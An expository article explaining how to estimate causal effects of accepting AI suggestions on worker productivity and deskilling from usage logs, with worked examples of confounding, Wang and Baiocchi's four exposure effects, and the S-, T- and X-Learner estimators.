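# Estimating the effect of accepting AI suggestions on human performance and skill from usage logs

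## What usage logs record and what a causal effect is

A usage log records the suggestions an AI assistant shows, the user's response to each one, and the work that follows. Programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot produce these logs, as do assistants that draft replies for customer-service staff. Employers and AI developers use the logs to estimate whether the AI makes people faster or better at their work. Some researchers would also like to use them to answer a harder question, which is whether relying on the AI leads to deskilling. Deskilling means that, after a period of AI use, people perform worse without the AI than they would have if they had not used it during that period.

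To answer either question, an analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened had the person worked differently. Logs record only what happened. Meta-learners, a family of statistical methods that includes the X-Learner, use ordinary prediction models to estimate the missing outcome, and can do so separately for different kinds of people. The reliability of the result depends on what the log records and omits.

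### One log entry

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, describe the log of a coding assistant at a large technology company. The assistant shows its suggestion as grey text at the cursor, and the developer accepts it with a keystroke. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, worked with logs from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an assistant drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The worker can send the draft with one click, revise it first, or ignore it. Side by side, an entry from each looks roughly like this:

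| Field | Coding assistant | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown | The suggested code and the code already in the file | The drafted diagnosis and solution |
| Response | Accepted or not; share of the suggestion accepted; later edits to it | Sent as it stood, edited before sending, or ignored |
| Time | Moment of the request; delay before the suggestion appeared | Start and end of the chat; typing and response times |
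| Task | File contents; name and version of the editor | Issue category; number of chats open at once |
| Later outcome | Code the developer writes by hand before the next suggestion | Customer's rating; whether the customer returns with the same issue within three days |

The logs record outcomes least well. The coding log stops tracking a suggestion when the next one arrives, so a firm that wants to assess the quality of the code has to join the log to other records. At Taobao, only about 15% of chats received a rating.

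The response row also depends on what a study counts as acceptance. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a code-completion tool called Clover and logged how 55 programming students used it. They distinguish five responses to a suggestion: pressing tab and leaving the line alone, typing the suggestion out letter by letter, accepting and then editing, accepting and then deleting, and ignoring. They count a suggestion that the student accepts and then edits as rejected, whereas Ni and colleagues count an edited draft as use of the AI. The average Clover student accepted 18.4 suggestions outright and accepted then edited another 17.7, so including edited suggestions almost doubles the number of acceptances. Including them suits questions about reliance better, because a person who edits a suggestion has still relied on it for part of the work.

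Rejections are harder to interpret, because the same log entry can come from a developer who read the code and judged it wrong, one who dismissed it unread, or one who had stepped away. The logging software in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) marks a suggestion as rejected after 30 seconds of inactivity. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently found to be blind dismissals.

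### What the entry lacks

Neither entry contains a measure of the person's skill. Firms have stand-ins, such as length of service or past customer ratings. Jiang and colleagues compute each developer's acceptance rate over the previous seven days, but that rate describes past behaviour with the AI, and a low one could belong to an expert who needs no help or to a novice who distrusts the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that deployment records in general cover tasks, patterns of interaction and output, but not the person's capability without the AI, before or after a period of use.

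Usage logs also don't record how difficult the person found the task. Software can score a file's complexity, as *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions* does at each request, but the same file can be routine for the developer who wrote it and confusing for someone new to the team.

Usage logs also don't record what the person would have done alone. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate this from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code. It had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The model's figures were on average within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, and mostly longer. Epoch AI, another research organisation, also relied on language-model judges for its log-based estimate and concedes that it had no real comparison with unassisted engineers.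 Both organisations' figures for unassisted work are guesses, as are the human estimates METR used to check its model.

### Potential outcomes and average effects

The standard approach assigns two possible results to each case. For a customer chat, let W = 1 if the worker uses the AI's draft and W = 0 if not. Let Y(1) be the rating the chat would get with the draft and Y(0) the rating it would get without it. These ratings are the potential outcomes, and the effect on this chat is D = Y(1) − Y(0). The log records only one of these ratings. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019) call this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, which introduced the X-Learner. More data does not solve the problem, because different sets of individual effects can produce exactly the same log.

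Averages are more tractable. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over a whole population:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean. For Taobao that would be the mean change in rating if workers used the draft in every chat instead of in none.

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same mean among cases that share recorded characteristics X, such as the issue category and the worker's length of service:

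τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

One value of τ might be the mean effect of the draft on refund chats handled by workers with under three months' service. Analysts who promise effects "person by person" nearly always mean this quantity, which is a group mean. If half the workers in a group gain ten points from the AI and the other half lose ten, the group's CATE is zero. Künzel and colleagues show that, measured by squared error, the best estimate of the CATE is also the best available estimate of an individual's effect. No estimator can remove the error that comes from individuals varying around their group's mean.

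The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics:

e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x)

If workers use the draft in 30 of every 100 refund chats, the propensity score for a refund chat is 0.3.

Two assumptions connect these quantities to a log. Under unconfoundedness, acceptance is unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same recorded characteristics:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ W | X

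where ⊥ means "is independent of". A variable that affects both whether people accept and how well they perform is a confounder. Ni and colleagues found that workers used the assistant less when they had more chats open at once, and juggling chats plausibly slows replies whatever the AI does. That confounder is harmless so long as the log includes the number of open chats, because the analyst can compare chats with the same number. Skill is a confounder with no field of its own. Nor can an analyst test the assumption directly, since a test would need the very outcomes that are missing.

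Overlap is the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of going either way. Künzel and colleagues write it with fixed limits that keep the propensity score away from both ends:

0 < e_min < e(x) < e_max < 1

At Taobao, 17.9% of the workers who had the assistant never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. For these workers, the log contains no comparison of the same person with and without the draft. Coding logs can have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to predict, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. The model was right 92.2% of the time on a sample balanced between accepted and rejected suggestions. In that sample, therefore, the less likely response had, on average, a chance of under 8%. The assumptions are in tension because each extra field makes unconfoundedness easier to believe but may also push propensity scores towards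 zero or one.

If both assumptions hold, the choice to accept or reject is effectively random among cases with the same x, so the difference in mean outcome between the accepted and rejected cases equals τ(x).

### A thousand workers and an effect of zero

Suppose a firm offers an AI assistant to 500 strong workers and 500 weak ones for some months, and its usage log does not record skill. Each worker either accepts the assistant's suggestions or does not. Strong workers accept with probability 0.2 and weak workers with probability 0.8. The firm then tests everyone without the AI. Strong workers score 80 and weak workers score 60, whether or not they accepted suggestions, so the true effect of acceptance on each worker's unaided performance is zero.

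| | Accept | Do not accept | Later unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong workers | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| Weak workers | 400 | 100 | 60 |
| Mean score | 64 | 76 | |

The accepters average (100 × 80 + 400 × 60) / 500 = 64, and the others average (400 × 80 + 100 × 60) / 500 = 76. An analyst with this log could easily report that the AI has greatly reduced its users' skill, because the accepters score 12 points lower.

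The gap splits into two pieces:

E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1] + (E[Y(0) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0])

The first term on the right is the mean effect on those who accepted. The second is selection, the difference between the two groups that would exist even if nobody had used the AI. Here −12 = 0 + (64 − 76), so the entire observed difference is due to selection.

A skill field in the log would solve the problem, because strong workers score 80 and weak workers score 60 whether or not they accept suggestions. Without that field, all workers look alike, so the estimated propensity score is 0.5 for everyone and overlap appears to be perfect. A log of a million such workers would give the same estimate of minus 12, with a much narrower margin of error. If the strong workers had accepted suggestions more often than the weak ones, the comparison would have shown a gain.

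As in the example, Ni and colleagues found that workers with lower customer ratings before the rollout tended to use the assistant more. Companies also use the raw comparison in practice. GitHub offers them a dashboard with an "adoption multiplier", which divides the average number of pull requests (submitted code changes) merged by engaged Copilot users by the average for passive users. If the first group averages 20 a month and the second 10, the multiplier is 2, and GitHub presents it as a guide to the increase that deeper engagement could bring. The same calculation for the invented firm gives 64 / 76, or about 0.84, even though the tool has no effect.

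### Why analysts use logs anyway

An experiment that assigns the AI at random removes selection, but researchers still use logs, partly because they contain more data. Fan estimates that controlled learning studies have between tens and about a thousand participants, while deployment records contain millions of conversations. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) had 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers.

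They also explain why they ran no experiment. Copilot was already in general use at the company, so a trial would have meant taking it from a random subset of engineers, which would have disrupted their work and driven them to other tools. It would also have measured the harm of losing an assistant, which may not equal the benefit of having one. The best time for a clean trial is usually before the rollout, and the trial can be short. Alibaba gave its drafting assistant to about half of 5,940 new workers, chosen at random, for four weeks in early 2024, then launched it for everyone the day after the trial ended.

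Cost is another obstacle to experiments, and paying participants does not always secure their cooperation. METR (2026) began an experiment in August 2025 in which software developers listed their own upcoming tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. The pay was $50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier study. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR judged the resulting estimate unreliable and listed observational data among the alternatives. Usage logs avoid these refusals because nobody has to give up AI. However, developers who will not work without AI appear in the logs only as AI users, so their preference still affects the comparison.

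### When the AI does the whole task

The discussion so far assumes that the AI makes suggestions and a person accepts or rejects them, but much AI use no longer works that way. Agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks, and according to GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics*, they do not follow a "suggest then accept" flow. GitHub's sample record for agent edits has 345 generation events, 2,342 lines added, 947 deleted, and zero acceptances. An analyst who defined treatment as a logged acceptance would classify that user as not using AI.

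Other agents do log acceptances, but of a different kind. Anthropic documents an event that Claude Code emits whenever there is a decision on whether the agent may use a tool, for example to edit a file. The event records the decision as "accept" or "reject" and gives its source. If the source is "config", the software decided without asking anyone, perhaps because of company policy or because the user had chosen not to be asked again, but the event does not show which. An analyst can keep only the entries where a person answered a prompt, but this excludes everything the agent did with automatic approval.

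*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a later Alibaba customer service system in which the AI now handles whole chats of certain standard kinds by default, unless a supervising worker takes over. The human choice in this log is to take over, and some takeovers begin when an algorithm flags a chat as at risk. If nobody stepped in, the worker may have watched the chat and approved of it, or may never have opened it.

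Delegation also makes Y(0) harder to define. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise. For such work, the alternative to using the AI is not doing the task, so the hours "saved" would never have been spent. This is one reason METR treats its own estimate, a time saving of roughly 1.5 to 13 times on tasks its staff did with Claude Code, as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. Effects on skill are hard to estimate for a different reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialised supervisory jobs may contribute to skill erosion over time, but a log in which a person's only entries are takeovers contains very little of the unaided work needed to test this.

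## Four different effects, of which deskilling is one

How well a person works today depends on whether they have the AI now and whether they had it before. The potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) describe a single task and don't include earlier AI use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, add that history. They consider people who make a series of decisions, such as doctors diagnosing patients, while software shows or hides its recommendation each time.

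Write Y(past, now) for the result at a given moment, with 1 for AI and 0 for no AI. Y(1, 0), for example, is the score of a worker who had the AI on every earlier task but does not have it on this one. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, here in simplified notation:

| Effect | Formula | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Global | E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)] | AI all along, against never |
| Immediate | E[Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] | AI for the first time now, against never |
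| Habituation | E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] | AI all along, against AI for the first time now |
| Skilling | E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] | AI until now but not now, against never |

A negative skilling effect suggests deskilling, and a positive one suggests that people learned something from the AI that they retain when working without it. All four effects can change over time, so each formula refers to a particular moment.

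The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, because Y(0, 1) appears once with each sign and cancels:

E[Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] = E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The skilling effect does not appear in that sum. It belongs to a different one:

global effect = skilling effect + E[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

The last term is how much an experienced user's performance drops when the AI is taken away. If a firm switches the AI off for a day, the fall in scores measures this drop, which can be large simply because the AI is good. To find the skilling effect, the firm also needs to know how those workers would have scored if they had never used the AI.

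The definitions are clearest when the AI stays the same throughout, as Wang and Baiocchi assume. They also assume that the AI gives a single recommendation and that workers do not influence one another. They acknowledge that large language models fall outside this setting, because their output is free text that depends on the user's prompts and may adapt to the user.

### Better work with the AI, worse work without it

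Suppose an insurer scores its claims handlers out of 100. In the first month they average 60 without the AI and 70 with it. Six months later, their average scores would be:

| | With AI today | Without AI today |
|---|---|---|
| AI for the past six months | 80 | 58 |
| No AI until today | 74 | 66 |

The global effect is 80 − 66 = 14, the sum of an immediate effect of 8 and a habituation effect of 6. The skilling effect is 58 − 66 = −8. A manager who tracks only assisted performance sees it rise from 70 to 80 and misses that the same people have become worse at handling claims alone.

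The AI users' unaided score has fallen by only 2 points since the first month, from 60 to 58. But handlers who never had the AI improved with experience from 60 to 66, so the skilling effect is −8 points. A before-and-after test would therefore understate the damage. If the AI users had reached 63 instead, the test would show a 3-point gain, although the skilling effect would still be −3.

The global effect also grew, from 10 points to 14. Wang and Baiocchi split such a change into the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, here (8 − 10) + 6 = 4. The AI now helps a first-time user 2 points less than it did in the first month, perhaps because handlers with six months' experience need less help, but practice with the AI adds 6 points.

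The signs of the immediate and habituation effects can suggest a remedy. If the global effect is still 14 but first-time users would score 84 today, the immediate effect is 18 and the habituation effect is −4, so the benefit fades with use. People may have begun to trust the AI too much, or to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. If first-time users would score 62 instead, the immediate effect is −4 and the habituation effect is 18. The AI then lowers scores at first and raises them once people learn to use it, which is a reason to train them before they use it on real claims.

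None of these signs shows whether deskilling occurred, because the immediate, habituation and global effects use only three of the four cells in the table. The fourth cell, which contains 58, could be 40 or 75 without changing any of those effects.

### Why acceptance is hard to define as a treatment

The four effects compare having the AI with not having it. An employer can control whether workers have it by switching the tool on or off before any suggestion appears. Acceptance comes later, after the worker has seen and judged the suggestion.

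Rejecting a suggestion is therefore different from working without AI. A programmer who reads a suggested function, rejects it and writes a better one may have taken the idea from the suggestion. Accepted and rejected cases both belong to the "with AI today" column, so comparing them does not estimate any of the four effects.

Accepted suggestions also include ones that didn't change the person's decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to require cash bail. A rule-based tool computed a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random subset. The treatment was seeing the recommendation, whether or not the judge followed it. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of the cases where they didn't see it and about 75.5%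 of the cases where they did.

A usage log from the second group would show acceptance in three-quarters of cases, but most of those decisions would have been the same without the tool. If seeing a recommendation never turned a judge against it, the recommendation changed the decision in only about 7% of those acceptances. Wang and Baiocchi call a decision "yielding" if the person follows the recommendation but would have disagreed with it had they decided alone, and "always aligned" if they would have agreed with it either way. Both look the same in a log. An always-aligned acceptance can still save time, as when a programmer accepts a line they were about to type, but it doesn't change what the person decides.

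Among yielding decisions, a correct suggestion and an incorrect one are different treatments. Take a yes-or-no decision, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Yielding to a correct recommendation turns a wrong decision into a right one, an effect of +1. Yielding to an incorrect recommendation does the reverse, an effect of −1. If the AI is right with probability μ, and people yield equally often to good and bad advice, the mean effect of yielding is

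μ × 1 + (1 − μ) × (−1) = 2μ − 1

The mean effect is 0.5 for an AI that is right 75% of the time and −0.2 for one that is right 40% of the time. Wang and Baiocchi derive the same formula and also model people who gradually learn which advice to trust. If those people end up yielding only to correct advice, the mean effect rises from 0.5 to 1, even though the AI is no more accurate.

Causal inference normally assumes that there are no such differences. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states this assumption, called consistency, as the requirement that there are no other versions of the treatment. A weaker form allows several versions, but *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) points out that the result then applies only where the versions occur in the same proportions as in the sample. So an effect of acceptance estimated from last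 year's log may not hold after a model update changes how often the suggestions are right.

Versions of the treatment can also differ between the groups being compared. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) warns that hidden versions may not be balanced. If senior programmers accept mostly correct code while juniors accept more faulty code, acceptance may appear to help seniors more in the log. The difference in code quality would contribute to that gap even if both groups responded identically to any given suggestion.

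For skill, the relevant treatment is a habit. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable while the accumulation erodes the skill. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, put this into an equation. Let S be a worker's skill, S̄ the most they could reach, u the share of work they do with AI, and κ the speed of learning and forgetting. Then

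dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

and skill drifts towards S̄(1 − u). A worker who uses AI half the time ends up with half their potential skill. That figure is an assumption of the model and not a measurement, but the equation shows why one acceptance barely matters. It changes u for a moment, while S depends on u over months.

An analyst who treated each sequence of acceptances as a separate treatment would soon run out of data, because sixty working days, each with or without AI, allow 2⁶⁰ histories, about a billion billion. The definitions of the four effects avoid this problem by using only the two simplest histories, in which the worker has so far used AI every day or not at all.

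Access is easier to define than acceptance, but people with the same access can still use the tool differently. Fan separates the condition a system assigns, such as giving answers or hints, from the mental work the person actually does. A student can read hints passively or check a supplied answer line by line. The effect of access averages over such choices, so employers can use it to see what happened when they supplied the tool, but it is much less useful for finding which way of using the tool did harm.

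### What a log of constant use cannot contain

Suppose the insurer gives the AI to every handler on their first day, and all of them use it on every claim. The log contains only one of the four kinds of result, Y(1, 1), which averages 80. The skilling effect compares Y(1, 0) with Y(0, 0), and the log contains neither.

Now imagine a second insurer with an identical log, but whose handlers would score 70 without the AI today instead of 58. If handlers at both firms would score 66 had they never used the AI, the skilling effect is −8 at the first firm and +4 at the second. An estimator computes its result from the log alone, so it must return the same number for both firms and be wrong about at least one. A hundred times as many claims would make the estimate of the aided score, 80, more precise but would not solve this problem. A meta-learner has the same problem because the log contains no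 unaided outcomes on which to train a prediction model.

This failure does not depend on confounding. Suppose the insurer gives the AI to a randomly chosen half of its handlers and never gives it to the rest. Randomization removes selection, so the difference between the two halves is an unbiased estimate of the global effect. But if everyone with the AI always uses it, Y(1, 0) is still not observed. The probability of working without AI is zero among people with a history of using it, which violates overlap.

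Even when experienced users work unaided, the logs may not record how they perform. If the AI goes down for an afternoon, for example, software that opens an entry only when it shows a suggestion records none of their work. Better records would help only partly because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes, system changes and difficult tasks can cause both the disruption and the poor performance that accompanies it.

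Most real logs are less extreme. At Taobao, about three-quarters of the workers who had the drafting assistant used it in some chats and not in others. The chats in which they ignored the draft resemble Y(1, 0), but the AI was available throughout and the workers chose when to do without it. These chats therefore still show assisted performance and do not directly measure what a worker can do alone.

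Using assisted performance as a stand-in for unaided performance can hide differences between people who use AI and people who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first with AI available and later without it. First-stage performance overestimated later unaided performance by 0.22 correct items a minute for people who had requested AI, and underestimated it by 0.15 for those who hadn't. In the later stage, those who hadn't requested AI got 0.44 more items correct a minute, a gap that first-stage scores would have understated by 0.37. This gap is not an estimate of AI's effect on skill, because people chose whether to request AI.

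Randomised trials could supply the missing outcomes, but few have done so. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm assistance, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least one person used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or carried over after the assistance ended. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the screening and first extraction, and one human reviewer checked the extracted data. The reviewer changed the answer on repeated exposure for 36 trials. Even so, a few misclassified trials would not change the finding that most trials did not examine these effects.

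The review also found 52 trials that randomised individual decisions, usually so that the same person switched between working with and without the algorithm. In such a trial, the unassisted decisions come from people who have already used the algorithm, and the assisted decisions come from people who have used it only part of the time. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for people who grow steadily more inclined to follow the algorithm. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, people receive assistance on half their decisions, and the habit of following it eventually raises agreement by 20 percentage points, a long trial would underestimate the global effect by 8 percentage points. They propose a stepped double wedge design, in which people start and stop receiving assistance at randomly assigned times.

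### Skilled users and learners

Fan calls the wider version of this problem the stock–formation gap. The stock is the expertise people already have and use AI to apply, and formation is acquiring new expertise. The same person can do both, as when an experienced programmer learns an unfamiliar library. Fan argues that the use of existing expertise is far easier to observe in deployment data than the formation of new expertise.

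One reason is that deployment data lack any measure of unaided capability, either before a period of AI use (K₀) or after it (K₁). The AI cannot affect K₀, which comes first, so its effect on the change K₁ − K₀ equals its effect on K₁. This is the skilling effect, provided K₀ and K₁ are measured with the same test. Fan wants the test to cover more than a single task without AI, including what people remember after a delay and whether they can solve new kinds of problem.

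The other reason is who appears in the data. Fan combined public data on use of Anthropic's assistant with the educational requirements of 670 US occupations. Occupations requiring at least a bachelor's degree had an average AI exposure of 12–13%, compared with less than 1% for those requiring little preparation. This difference supports the claim that the data lean towards skilled work, but it is weak evidence that they lean towards people who have finished learning, because an occupation's average does not distinguish a trainee lawyer from a partner. Fan acknowledges this and adds that the data do not record whether a user is learning.

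Some platforms do record skill formation because they have tests or ratings built in. Fan cites an adaptive-learning platform with 3.2 million interactions and a competitive-programming site. For general-purpose assistants, Fan found no study that linked people's usage to their own later unaided performance at meaningful scale. Adding grades to a log is not enough to isolate AI's effect. Fan reanalysed data on 181 university students and found that they scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap could not be attributed to AI. Fan concludes that existing data cannot show whether AI erodes skill formation across a population.

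### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and giving it up

A negative skilling effect can come from people who lost a skill or from people who never acquired it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a capability the clinician already had. "Never-skilling" means that the capability never forms, and "mis-skilling" means that clinicians absorb the AI's errors into their own later reasoning. When "deskilling" is used more broadly to mean a negative skilling effect, it can cover all three.

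A baseline test helps to separate the loss of a skill from the failure to learn it. Suppose two claims handlers both score 58 without the AI today and would both have scored 66 had they never used it. Six months ago, one scored 64 and the other scored 50. The first has lost 6 points, while the second has gained 8 but would have gained 16. The skilling effect is −8 for each. The first may recover by practicing without the AI, whereas the second still has to learn the skill. *AI as Teammate* describes the loss of an existing skill as the most visible of these failures, because earlier assessments show that the person was once competent. A trainee who never learned the skill has no such record, so an employer that tests only for decline will miss the problem.

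People may also stop practising a skill for good reasons. In Caosun and Aral's model, someone who fully foresees the loss of skill may still choose to use AI, because the gains come before the losses. If we use the values from one of their illustrations and assume that the AI's own contribution, before diminishing returns, equals a fully skilled worker's output of 1, the best policy is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output starts at about 1.11, then settles at about 0.98 as skill falls to 0.875. The worker ends up less productive than before, but total discounted output is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI.

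The skilling effect in this example is −0.125 regardless of who made the choice. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker ends up worse off than if AI had never arrived. This can happen when a manager with a short horizon decides how much AI to use, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker elsewhere. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) observes that in their model short-run productivity rises wherever firms adopt AI, whether or not the deployment is harmful, so output figures do not reveal the trap. Whether deskilling is a mistake depends on who bears the loss and how often people will need the skill, so detecting it does not establish that anyone made one. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) adds that when AI is more reliable, workers need the skill less often but also have fewer occasions to practise it, so they may be least prepared for the rarest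 failures.

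## How the X-Learner and related estimators work

A meta-learner is a method for combining prediction models, which Künzel and colleagues call base learners. A base learner can be any ordinary prediction model, such as a linear regression, a neural network or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The method is the same whether the treatment is access, use or acceptance. The examples below use acceptance.

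Let μ₁(x) be the mean outcome that cases with characteristics x would have if people accepted the suggestion in all of them, and μ₀(x) the mean if they accepted it in none. The CATE is τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). A hat, as in μ̂₁, marks an estimate.

### One outcome model or two

The S-Learner (S for "single") fits one model, μ̂(x, w), to the whole log. Acceptance is just another input, alongside length of service or issue category. The analyst gets two predictions for the same case from the model, one with acceptance and one without, and subtracts:

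τ̂_S(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

If other inputs predict the outcome much better than acceptance does, the fitted model may hardly use acceptance, and the two predictions are then nearly equal. Künzel and colleagues saw this when they reanalysed a field experiment in Miami, in which canvassers held ten-minute doorstep conversations to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The original study found an average gain of 0.22 on a tolerance scale, about three standard errors above zero. An S-Learner built on random forests estimated a much lower average, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. This bias towards zero is useful when the treatment has no effect on most people.

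The T-Learner (T for "two") cannot leave acceptance out. It fits μ̂₁ to the accepted cases alone and μ̂₀ to the remaining cases alone, then subtracts:

τ̂_T(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

Prediction models shrink or smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, and they usually need to do this more when data are scarce. Suppose each year of service adds 3 points to a worker's score, with or without the AI. A model fitted to thousands of cases in which workers did not accept the suggestion may recover the 3 points, while a model fitted to thirty accepted cases shrinks them to 1. The T-Learner then estimates that the benefit of the AI falls by 2 points with every year of service, although the benefit is the same for everyone. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, warn that this problem is especially severe when the two groups differ in size.

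In *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Kennedy (2020) simulated data in which the treatment had no effect. Outcomes followed a jagged curve, and the chance of treatment was 10% in one half of the covariate's range and 90% in the other. The model for each group smoothed the curve too much or too little where that group was scarce. Subtracting one model's predictions from the other's therefore produced a complicated effect estimate instead of zero.

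### The three stages of the X-Learner

The X-Learner begins with the same two outcome models, but uses them differently.

**Stage 1.** Fit μ̂₁ to the accepted cases and μ̂₀ to the others.

**Stage 2.** Fill in each case's missing outcome with the model from the opposite group. For an accepted case the imputed effect is

D̃¹ = Y − μ̂₀(X)

and for a case without acceptance it is

D̃⁰ = μ̂₁(X) − Y

The X-Learner then fits one model, τ̂₁(x), that predicts D̃¹ from the characteristics of the accepted cases, and another, τ̂₀(x), that predicts D̃⁰ from the characteristics of the other cases. Both models estimate the CATE.

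**Stage 3.** Combine them:

τ̂(x) = g(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) τ̂₁(x)

where g(x) is a weight between 0 and 1. Künzel and colleagues recommend using the estimated propensity score, ê(x), as the weight.

If people rarely accept suggestions, ê is small and nearly all the weight falls on τ̂₁, even though τ̂₁ is fitted to only the few accepted cases. This weighting makes sense because the imputed effects behind τ̂₁ come from μ̂₀, which was fitted to plenty of data. The imputed effects behind τ̂₀ are more numerous, but they all depend on the poorly estimated μ̂₁.

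### A calculation by hand

Suppose a firm has 300 customer-service workers, each of whom either accepts the AI's drafts or does not. The firm scores their work out of 100, and its log records whether each worker is new or experienced.

| | Accepted | Did not accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff | 20 workers, mean 70 | 80 workers, mean 60 | +10 |
| Experienced staff | 10 workers, mean 82 | 190 workers, mean 80 | +2 |
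| All staff | 30 workers, mean 74.0 | 270 workers, mean 74.1 | −0.1 |

Tenure is a confounder here, and an analyst who ignored it would miss the gain in both groups.

The simplest base learner predicts the mean of each group. With it, the T-Learner estimates an effect of 70 − 60 = 10 for new staff and 82 − 80 = 2 for experienced staff.

For the X-Learner, consider a new worker who accepted the drafts and scored 75. Similar workers who did not accept averaged 60, so the imputed effect is 75 − 60 = 15. For one who accepted and scored 65, it is 5. Over all 20 accepters the mean is 70 − 60 = 10. A new worker who did not accept and scored 55 has an imputed effect of 70 − 55 = 15, and over all 80 the mean is again 70 − 60 = 10. The propensity score for new staff is 20/100 = 0.2, so the combined estimate is

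0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10

Among experienced staff both means are 2 and the propensity score is 10/200 = 0.05, which gives

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 2 = 2

The average effect over all 300 workers is (100 × 10 + 200 × 2) / 300, or about 4.7 points.

The X-Learner and T-Learner necessarily gave the same estimates here because the X-Learner's second stage used one mean per group. Subtracting a constant from every score in a group and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the scores and then subtracting the constant. The X-Learner can improve on the T-Learner only when its second stage smooths across groups or along a continuous scale such as months of service.

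The choice of base learner can matter as much as the choice of meta-learner. An S-Learner built on a linear regression with one term for tenure and one for acceptance can estimate only one effect of acceptance for all staff. On these data, it estimates 7.0 points for both new and experienced staff.

### Ten treated units

Künzel and colleagues show the benefit of the second stage with an example that has ten treated units, many untreated units and one characteristic, x. The treatment adds 1 to everyone's outcome. Outcomes without treatment follow a line that breaks at x = 0 and x = 0.5. There are enough untreated units for μ̂₀ to capture the breaks, but with only ten treated units an analyst would sensibly fit μ̂₁ as a straight line.

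Suppose the outcome without treatment is 3 at x = 0.4 and 5 at x = 0.6, and the outcome with treatment is 4 and 6, so the true effect is 1 at both points. A straight line fitted to the treated units cannot follow the jump and might pass through 4.6 and 5.4 instead. The T-Learner then estimates an effect of 4.6 − 3 = 1.6 at x = 0.4 and 5.4 − 5 = 0.4 at x = 0.6, even though each outcome model was a reasonable choice.

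The X-Learner subtracts μ̂₀ from the observed treated outcomes, which gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 6 − 5 = 1. Apart from noise, all ten imputed effects equal 1, and a straight line fits them well. The imputed effects for the untreated units contain the errors of the straight line fitted to the treated outcomes (4.6 − 3 = 1.6, for example). But if there are 990 untreated units, ê is about 0.01, so those errors get about 1% of the weight.

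The advantage depends on the effect being simpler than the outcomes. This is plausible for much office work, where scores may depend on the product, the customer and the time of day, while the benefit of the AI depends mostly on experience. Künzel and colleagues report that effects are often simpler in the real data they have used. This is still an assumption, and *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) illustrates the opposite case, in which the effect is as complex as the outcomes, and modelling each outcome accurately and subtracting the predictions does better than modelling the effect directly.

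### Unequal groups

In many usage logs, one group is much larger than the other, as in the example above, where nine in ten workers did not accept. Künzel and colleagues designed the X-Learner partly for such data, and they prove a result about how fast its error shrinks.

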